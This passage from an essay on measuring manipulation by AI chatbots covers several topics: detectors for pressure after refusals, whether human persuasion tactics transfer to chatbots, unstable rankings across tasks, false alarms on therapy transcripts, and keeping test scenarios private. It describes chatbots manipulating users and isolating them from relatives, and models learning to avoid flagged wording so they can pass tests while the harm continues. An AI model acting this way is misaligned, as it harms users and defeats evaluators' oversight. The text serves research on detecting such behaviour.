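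However, a judge can't detect pressure after a refusal unless it has access to the refusal. One solution is to run the software on the user's own device, where it can process both sides of the conversation and send researchers only weekly totals. These might include the number of requests, refusals, repeated requests and remarks that discouraged contact with a particular person. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a detector with openly available weights partly so that it could eventually run locally. Some volunteers would still need to share full transcripts so that researchers could check the totals.

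### Objections to borrowing a checklist from people

Tactics that work between people may fail when a chatbot uses them. A customer who has said yes to a salesperson may be embarrassed to back out, but may not feel that embarrassment with a chatbot. If so, the favours group and the conversation group would agree to the diary equally often. Researchers can use the human record to choose which tactics to test, then compare the groups to see whether those tactics work for a chatbot.

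A model's results on one task may not carry over to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how manipulative they were in five settings, including a sale, a debate and a negotiation. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order in every setting and 0 would mean no relationship. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sale.

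Part of this may come from how the settings were scored. Debate was scored by how far a jury changed its mind, and another setting by how much a model held back from a common fund. These may reflect different abilities or habits, and a ranking of six models can change a lot by chance. Even so, it would be unwise to declare a model safe because it behaved well in one sales scenario. Researchers should run the three-group experiment with several kinds of request, and with a companion as well as a shopping assistant.

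AI systems may also find tactics that no salesperson or recruiter has used. A judge with three labels would miss them, but their effects might still show up in the outcomes. Researchers could add a group in which the model pursues the diary request however it likes, within safety limits. If 55 per cent of that group agreed, compared with 40 per cent of the favours group, the model would have found something that favours alone didn't provide. People who didn't know the outcomes could then read the transcripts and suggest what it was. They would have to test the idea on new conversations, because anyone who searches enough transcripts will find a pattern by chance.

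The three tactics also have innocent uses, so labels for them may flag good coaching and therapy. Akpinar and colleagues say a single warning should not count as evidence of harm, since the same words can be harmless for one user and harmful for another.

False alarms could outnumber real cases. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and that a label catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 90 manipulative conversations and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of its flags will be correct. Testers should include real coaching and therapy transcripts, with consent, and report how often their labels flag these transcripts. They could also record whether the user chose the goal, knows why the steps are getting larger and can stop without a penalty. A therapy patient would usually meet all three conditions, whereas the victim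 of a romance scam doesn't know what the steps are for.

Publishing a test allows companies to train models to pass it. Liao and colleagues used the failures their benchmark exposed to train a filter that detects harmful companion replies. This is a good use of the failures, but a company that does the same needs new scenarios to find out whether its filter recognises harmful replies unlike those it was trained on. Testers could publish their labels and experimental designs while an independent organisation kept the scenarios private and replaced them regularly. For example, it could replace a scenario about a sister and an investment with one about a colleague and a request to move house.

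Even when test scenarios are kept private, a model can learn to avoid suspicious wording in general. It might never tell a user to keep something from her sister and still leave her less inclined to call her. Weekly questions about whom the user has seen and phoned would be harder to train against, because her answers depend on what she did rather than on the model's wording.
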